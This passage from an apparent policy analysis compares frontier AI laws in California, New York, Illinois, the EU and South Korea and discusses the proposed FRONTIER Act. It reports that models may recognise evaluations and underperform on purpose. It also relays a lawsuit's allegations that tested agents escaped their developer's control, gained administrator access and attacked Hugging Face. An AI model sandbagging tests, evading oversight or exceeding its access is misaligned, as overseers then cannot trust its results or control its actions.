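| Measurable outcomes | Leaks and equipment tests | Flight and simulator tests | Daily losses, but few crises | Test scores with an uncertain link to harm |
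| Accident data | Decades of incidents | Detailed worldwide records | Long records, but models used recent years | Few incidents and no catastrophe |

Hiring expert staff may be the easiest condition to meet, though it will be expensive. Wakeham told Parliament that his department had raised inspectors' pay by 23% and still faced stiff competition for their skills. AI companies compete at least as hard for researchers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testers, but Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that it has no mandate to require incident reports or enforce rules.

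Regulators in the United States mostly lack the power to reject a developer's safety framework. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but the law does not require a regulator to approve the framework first. Ayres and Braithwaite's model relies on that approval to stop companies from promising too little. Proposals for an adequacy standard would address this gap.

Prior approval would also have to be fast. HSE completed 92 assessments in the first 22 months of its new system, and operators could keep working in the meantime. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times in five months in 2026, so a regulator with a similar process might still be reviewing one version when the next arrived. Reviewing only major changes would help, though someone other than the developer would need to decide what counts as major.

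Measurement is a harder problem. Anthropic found with biological knowledge that a model can pass the available tests without anyone knowing whether it would help a real attacker. Mehta notes that frontier models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, so a reassuring result can be misleading in a way that a pressure reading on an oil platform is not. Mehta suggests an AI equivalent of bank capital rules, in which riskier or less thoroughly tested models would require stronger safeguards. One proposed measure gives an hour of testing full weight if the tester can inspect the model's internals, but only a fifth if the tester can only use the model from outside. Mehta calls these weights illustrative placeholders. A regulator that treated them as precise could repeat the mistake that banking supervisors made.

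Reviewing each company separately could also miss shared weaknesses. Mehta's example is a jailbreak that works on one company's AI agents and then on similar systems elsewhere. Banks had a comparable problem in 2007 and 2008, when many held related assets and suffered losses together.

Outside participation is also weaker in AI. Offshore workers live on the platform, so they have an obvious reason to care about its safety, and operators must consult their elected safety representatives on the safety case. Most people at risk from a misused AI model don't work for its developer. Independent auditors could represent some of their interests, but only if there are limits on how the developer chooses and pays them.

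The biggest problem with all three comparisons is that oil, aviation and banking had decades of measurements and accidents to learn from, while AI companies began publishing safety frameworks only in 2023. No regulator can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way the FAA estimated future crashes. This is a strong reason to doubt any system that approves a model because its estimated risk is below a set threshold.

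Doubts about risk estimates are a weaker argument against checking safeguards. In 1995 HSE listed the adequacy of risk models and data among the issues its assessments had raised. Some managers doubted how far anyone should rely on the estimates in the safety cases, though most found risk assessment useful. Assessors could still identify substandard equipment or an escape route that needed better fire protection. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a developer protects its model weights or whether its monitoring system detects a simulated attack, even if the regulator could not say how much risk remained.

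An accident record would improve those judgements, but the accidents themselves could do great harm. Tony Barrell, the first head of HSE's offshore division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) that it often takes a major accident to expose shortcomings in regulation. Oil regulators can also learn from leaks that never ignite, and AI regulators could learn from incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, but nobody yet knows which kinds of AI incident are reliable warnings of a catastrophe.

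## What do the laws now in force require, and who enforces them?

California's S.B. 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

The American laws mostly require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it, follow it and tell the truth about it. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks from their most powerful models, and the Commission can take a model off the European market.

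### California turns a company policy into a legal duty

S.B. 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, the companies above both its compute and revenue thresholds. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy, such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation. Because the law now requires these companies to comply with their frameworks, ignoring one is a violation, as is failing to publish one.

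The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how staff set capability thresholds and test for them, what safeguards they apply, and how they review those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's internal governance, its security for unreleased model weights, its response to critical safety incidents and its use of outside assessors. The company must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

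But S.B. 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. For example, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the law does not specify how many outside tests the developer must commission or what they must cover. OpenAI's framework leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and a clear description of that policy would arguably satisfy the requirement.

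Companies can also change their frameworks without anyone's permission. They must review the framework at least once a year, and after a material change they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. S.B. 53 has no rule that keeps the old version binding in the meantime. A company could therefore argue that it may loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change up to 30 days later. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

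Each time a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that leading companies already publish can serve as these reports.

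Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A California Legislature bill analysis shows that lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office.

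S.B. 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover a blog post or an executive's interview, because it is not limited to frameworks and other official documents. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely believes a careless claim could still put the company in breach.

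### A fine of up to $1 million

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. It applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum was originally $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis.

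A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The total could be much higher if a court found many violations, but S.B. 53 has no rule for counting them. If a developer skips a promised test on one model and then keeps that model in service for 100 days, a court could treat this as one violation or possibly as a hundred.

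S.B. 53 requires frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but its penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. The state could fine smaller ones only if they violated some other law. New York and Illinois limit their main penalties in the same way.

S.B. 53 does not authorise the Attorney General to inspect a developer, approve its framework or stop a release. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but cannot issue fines. In their findings, California's legislators describe the law as an effort to create more transparency and acknowledge that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

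### New York adds a regulator

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version is much closer to California's law. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

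New York's wording still differs slightly from California's. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. New York's Attorney General might cite this difference to challenge a vague framework, but it would be a weak basis for arguing that a clearly described safeguard is inadequate.

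New York's main addition is a permanent office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, will receive incident reports and summaries of internal-deployment risk. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for those summaries, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. Starting in 2028, DIGIT must also report each year on what it has learned, and it may recommend changes to the law.

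DIGIT can also write rules. The statute allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks or provide information after an incident. New York could therefore ask for new kinds of evidence without passing another law, which may help because companies rewrite their frameworks several times a year. But the examples in the statute all concern information, so it is unclear whether DIGIT could legally set a maximum level of risk.

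From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the developer's major owners and three contacts for official inquiries, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statute gives DIGIT no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

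A company that doesn't register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. DIGIT can impose this penalty itself after a hearing. For more serious violations, such as failing to follow a safety framework or hiding an incident, the Attorney General has to go to court.

Charging developers for DIGIT's costs could help it avoid the shortage of expert staff that weakened oversight in other industries, since the office would not depend entirely on the state budget. But DIGIT is starting small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026. DIGIT has since opened its registration portal. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement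 unit on 17 November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has set quarterly deadlines for the internal-deployment summaries.

A new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, will provide some technical help. It has $55 million in donations and capital and will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). More than 80 New York scientists will contribute, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers could test a released model and compare the results with the developer's claims, but they would need the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

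### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's S.B. 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as substantially modelled on California's law. The Illinois law mainly adds an annual independent audit of whether large developers have complied with its framework and disclosure requirements, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. The first audits are due in 2028.

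The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in stages. Its requirements for registration, release reports and incident reports, and its ban on false statements, apply from 1 January 2027. The framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The delay should matter little for the largest American companies, which California already requires to publish frameworks.

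Incident reports go to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. As in New York, developers must register and help pay for running the system. Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of the bill made failing to commission an audit a separate violation and set the same $1,000 daily penalty for failing to register as New York does.

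Illinois would also defer to federal standards more than California or New York would. Those two states may let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole law if the standard also included equivalent audits, but Congress has not created one.

Until it does, the three laws will overlap. A large developer will normally publish one framework for the whole country, so breaking a single commitment in it could violate the law in all three states. Once Illinois's framework requirement takes effect in 2028, the combined maximum penalty for a first violation will be $3 million.

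### The European Union requires developers to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the European market. Its strictest rules for these developers apply to systemic-risk models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will.

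Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that run it. "Systemic risk" is much broader than "catastrophic risk" in the American laws because it includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

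Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the chapter agrees to write a safety framework and apply it to each systemic-risk model. It must consider at least four risks for each one: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

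Signatories must also decide in advance what level of each risk they would accept, using measurable tiers where possible and leaving a safety margin. After testing the model and adding safeguards, they compare the remaining risk with those criteria. If it is too high, they must reduce it before going ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. California's law has no equivalent requirement. Signatories choose their own criteria, however, so one with a high tolerance for risk could still follow the procedure correctly.

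Signatories to the Code give their regulator more documentation than any state law requires. They send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their full framework and a detailed report on each model. The report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable, and is normally due by the time the model reaches the EU market.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act applies whether or not a developer signs. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signing can reduce a later fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

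### What the Commission can now do

The Commission has been able to demand documents and information since its enforcement powers began in August. If these do not show whether a developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The developer may have to provide access through a programming interface or hand over source code.

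The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can also require the developer to mitigate that risk. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers in those talks legally binding.

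Developers that violate these rules intentionally or negligently face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses access to a model, ignores a required measure, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

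These powers make the EU regime the closest of the four to Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, but it lacks an important part of that model because the Commission does not have to approve a company's framework before the company uses it. A developer can release a model on its own judgement, and the AI Office may challenge that judgement later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

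### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK has no law specifically for frontier developers, but its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has expert testers who evaluate advanced models, often before release. Developers share models voluntarily, and the Institute cannot demand access, fine a company or delay a release. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but no such law was in force by early December 2026. California, by contrast, can punish a developer for breaking a promise but has no comparable team to examine its models.

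South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above the government's compute threshold of 10^26 operations must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout each system's life. They must also maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

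The Korean duties are closer to the EU's than to California's because they include mitigation, but the penalties are far weaker. The maximum fine for defying an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The fine alone gives a global AI company little reason to comply, though it might do so to protect its reputation or its access to Korean customers.

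| Regime | Main duty | Who receives information | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and make no false statements about it | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration | Public and DIGIT | Attorney General, in court; DIGIT for registration | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | 1 January 2027 |
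| Illinois, S.B. 315 | As in California, plus registration and an annual audit | Public, emergency management agency and Attorney General | Attorney General, in court; the agency for registration | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Evaluate systemic-risk models and mitigate their risks | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
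| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and mitigate risks from the largest systems | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

### Honesty, process and the level of risk

Most of the duties in the three American laws concern honesty. Developers must publish their frameworks, summarise their test results, report incidents, justify changes and avoid misleading statements. A company could meet these duties and still release a very dangerous model, provided it was open about what it was doing.

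Other duties are procedural. A large developer must have thresholds, review its safeguards before release, update its framework and, in Illinois, hire an auditor. These rules make it harder for a company to overlook a danger, but the company still decides what to do about any danger it finds.

None of the three states sets a limit on the risk itself, but the duty to follow the framework can make a limit binding if the company has written one. If a developer promises never to release a model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard, California's Attorney General can enforce that promise. An open-ended framework like Google's gives the state much less to enforce.

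The EU and South Korea regulate the level of risk, because both require developers to mitigate it. Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it gives substantial help with biological weapons, reports this accurately and releases the model with weak filters. If the company's framework allowed the release, California would have little basis to penalize it under S.B. 53. The European Commission could evaluate the model, demand stronger filters and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn. It would still have to decide how much risk is too much, since the AI Act sets no numerical limit.

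### Enforcement so far

An early accusation under S.B. 53 shows how hard it can be to hold a company to its own wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

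If a court accepted that kind of defence, companies would benefit from writing unclear frameworks. A judge could instead interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, but S.B. 53 contains no such rule. The Midas Project could not take the question to court under S.B. 53, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

Incident reports and internal-deployment summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders don't know how many the Office of Emergency Services has received or how carefully it reads them. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual anonymised report on incidents, which should give the first official count.

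The European Commission requested information from developers in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. Such requests are an early step and do not mean the Commission has found a violation. They test whether companies will cooperate, and an incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine.

The biggest case so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a further allegation that OpenAI lost control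 of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some of them gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also points to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has since strengthened. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. No court has yet tested his allegations against OpenAI.

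CBS News reports that the case rests on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, both of which are much older than S.B. 53. These laws let Bonta seek a court order changing OpenAI's practices as well as financial penalties, while S.B. 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework. S.B. 53 may still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight. If that assurance was materially misleading about how the company managed catastrophic risk, it could violate S.B. 53's ban on false statements.

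The investigation also shows how much a state depends on information from the company it is investigating. Bonta opened a formal inquiry in September and served a subpoena later that month, using powers that S.B. 53 does not provide. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of obstruction. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with only some public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

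If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for the models it was testing, a judgement that S.B. 53 leaves to the developer.

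## Could a regulator require that a framework be adequate, and not only published?

Suppose a developer's framework has only one test for biological weapons risk, which is a short multiple-choice quiz, and promises that the chief executive will consider the score before each release. A new model answers almost every question correctly. The developer could still comply with S.B. 53 if the chief executive considered the score, released the model with weak filters and published the result accurately.

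An adequacy standard is a legal test of whether safeguards are good enough. It would let a regulator object that the quiz was a poor test, or that a model with that score needed stronger filters. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk comes close to one, but the American state laws have none. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the most detailed attempt to write an adequacy standard.

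### Minimum requirements set by rule

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June.

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows the state laws. Large developers would have to publish a framework, comply with it, hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance, and justify material changes within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, a point that California's law leaves open.

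The bill goes beyond the state laws by giving a federal official power over what frameworks contain. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to take public comment and issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements would have to address every subject a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, model weight security and incident response. The Under Secretary would review them at least once a year. In the example above, a rule might require the developer to run hands-on tests with experts in addition to the quiz.

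It is unclear how demanding the minimum requirements could be, because the bill doesn't specify whether they could set a level of safety, such as how well a model must resist jailbreaks, or only make developers describe their methods in more detail. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, published with the July bill, frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section of the bill requiring developers to publish a framework doesn't expressly include that duty. A court would probably infer it, since the requirements would otherwise have little purpose, but a developer facing daily fines would have good reason to dispute it.

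### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The bill also contains a general test of adequacy, called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets the test if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

A hypothetical model should bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 10% the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently tell which probability is closer to the truth, and the bill provides no method for estimating such probabilities or for comparing deaths with benefits such as faster drug research.

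Even with perfect estimates, a more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass the test. A developer could also leave out a cheap, effective safeguard if the model's benefits already exceeded its risks. Britain's offshore oil rules would not allow this, because operators there must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

A private verifier licensed by the Under Secretary would apply the test, and only the very largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was good enough.

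However, the bill sets no fine for failing the test. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access, skipping a required report or misrepresenting the facts. But if the verifier found its safeguards inadequate, the developer could apparently reply that it disagreed, publish a redacted copy of the report and keep selling the model. The July bill mainly requires developers to get an outside opinion on whether their safeguards are adequate. An unfavorable opinion might bring damaging publicity and would alert other officials to the problem, but the bill gives the government little power to act on it.

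The Under Secretary might be able to use the minimum requirements to make developers fix serious weaknesses. If a rule required every framework to include a commitment to fix them by a deadline, a developer that missed the deadline would be breaking its own framework, which the bill does punish. Developers would probably challenge such a rule in court, arguing that it adds a penalty Congress left out.

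### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could directly suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order could last at most 45 days.

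To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the danger had passed. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

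Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A company could therefore lose access to its main product for up to 45 days before a judge considered any other challenge. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn a final order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious". Under that standard, judges ask whether the Secretary had reasonable grounds rather than deciding for themselves how dangerous the model is. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

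These powers leave a wide gap between a weak safeguard and an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses early. An obvious addition would be an order to correct a specific safeguard. In the opening example, the Secretary could then require the developer to strengthen its filters without having to prove that an attack was close.

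The Hugging Face breach prompted another proposed change to the FRONTIER Act. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee vote in September.

### Federal control without a statute

The federal government has already held back models without waiting for Congress. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. That month, by ARI's account, the administration intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

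*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint for a federal law, claims more broadly that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a statute, so it has an interest in making the current arrangement look arbitrary. If its account is right, the government has been using the power to stop a release, one of the strongest a regulator can have, without a dedicated law to define a safety standard, set a time limit or provide an appeal. A company that wants federal contracts or goodwill may find it hard to refuse even an informal request.

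The FRONTIER Act would partly replace this system. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other restriction imposed for that reason. But this limit might not apply to an official who cited a less urgent danger or a different reason, such as foreign policy.

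### Who would judge adequacy, and when?

Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would set binding standards for frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. Government examiners would check that a developer's framework met the standards and that the developer followed it. ARI models part of this on the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors monitor the largest US banks continuously. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would have to stop further work or deployment until they resolved the dispute.

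OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, leaves the decision with the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but could only recommend safeguards. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) focuses on stopping a system after something has gone wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced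 the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model, because it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

Two more proposals would put the judgement before deployment. The American AI Security Act provides for a pre-deployment review, and the campaign group ControlAI wants a licensing system. Under a licensing system, the developer has to persuade the authority that it should be allowed to go ahead, whereas with an emergency order the government has to show why the developer should stop. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, because the side that has to prove its case will often lose.

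| Proposal | Who judges the safeguards? | When? | What happens if they fall short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifier | At least every six months | Recommendations; the Commerce Secretary can act if the risk is imminent |
| ARI's blueprint | Federal regulator | Regular examinations during development and use | Penalties, and a halt while a dispute continues |
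| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI advises, developer decides | Before public release | Published findings and recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After an incident | Order to slow or shut down the system |
| Licensing | Public licensing authority | Before permission | No permission |

### Can a regulator set a standard without measuring the risk?

The most basic objection to an adequacy standard is that there is no agreed way to measure the risk. This is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks, because the bill lets each verifier propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. The result of the comparison could depend on which verifier a developer hired.

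Supporters see this variety as an advantage. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a legislature could write them, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. But unreliable work could be hard to detect before a disaster happens.

ARI offers a more practical answer. Its standards would define thresholds by a model's behaviour or test results, and draw on what developers have already shown they can do. A regulator could then reject the short quiz in the opening example without estimating the probability of a biological attack.

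ARI also wants a rule that each new set of standards must keep the public at least as safe as the previous one did. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if a better method made it unnecessary, but it would have to show that safety had not declined, which raises the original measurement problem again.

### Expertise, capture and delay

A regulator also needs people who can recognise a bad safety argument. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that this funding would have covered fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act authorises no such sum, and the fees it would charge developers would pay only for a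 registration system. Yet the new Under Secretary would have to complete three sets of rules in 180 days.

The government has some knowledge that the companies lack. As OpenAI points out, federal agencies have classified intelligence and specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They may understand better than an AI developer which parts of a weapons project are hard, and so which kinds of help from a model matter. OpenAI wants CAISI to build up its staff before it takes on mandatory evaluations. That is sensible, but it would leave the developers' judgement unchecked until then. ARI wants government examinations to start immediately, with dedicated funding.

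Hiring more experts could also increase the risk of capture, since many qualified people work for AI developers or may want to later. ARI would rotate examination teams, restrict movement between examiners and the companies they examine, and keep the final decision on standards with the government. These rules would make capture less likely but would also make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts.

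Delay is a problem mainly for proposals that require a judgement before release. Trump has repeatedly argued that regulation could slow the United States in its race with China, as McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this delay because a developer could release a model without waiting for approval. Verifiers would have to report within seven days if a new capability or other change invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

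OpenAI proposes to limit delay by setting a legal deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty, so underfunding CAISI would let dangerous models through. A typical licensing system would make the developer wait for the evaluation, which would hold back safe models if the regulator were underfunded. OpenAI's deadline would also give developers a reason to oppose funding for the body that evaluates them.

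### Political misuse

An official with the power to stop a model could use that power to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help a competitor. The FRONTIER Act gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would also appoint, but could ignore the advice. Courts could not review most challenges to a provisional order, so a weakly supported order could damage a company before a judge saw the evidence.

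The bill includes some protections. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and publish every final order, with redactions where necessary. A second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different facts. These limits look better compared with the informal restrictions of June 2026 than with no federal control at all.

Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force for up to a fixed period while the judge considered the request. This would protect companies better than 45 days without ordinary court review, and the government could still act immediately.

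Neither limit prevents the government from favouring a company by not acting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order but doesn't have to, so an administration could ignore a warning about a company it liked. State attorneys general could sue over violations of the bill's reporting and verification rules, but they could not issue emergency orders.

### Would a federal standard replace stronger state laws?

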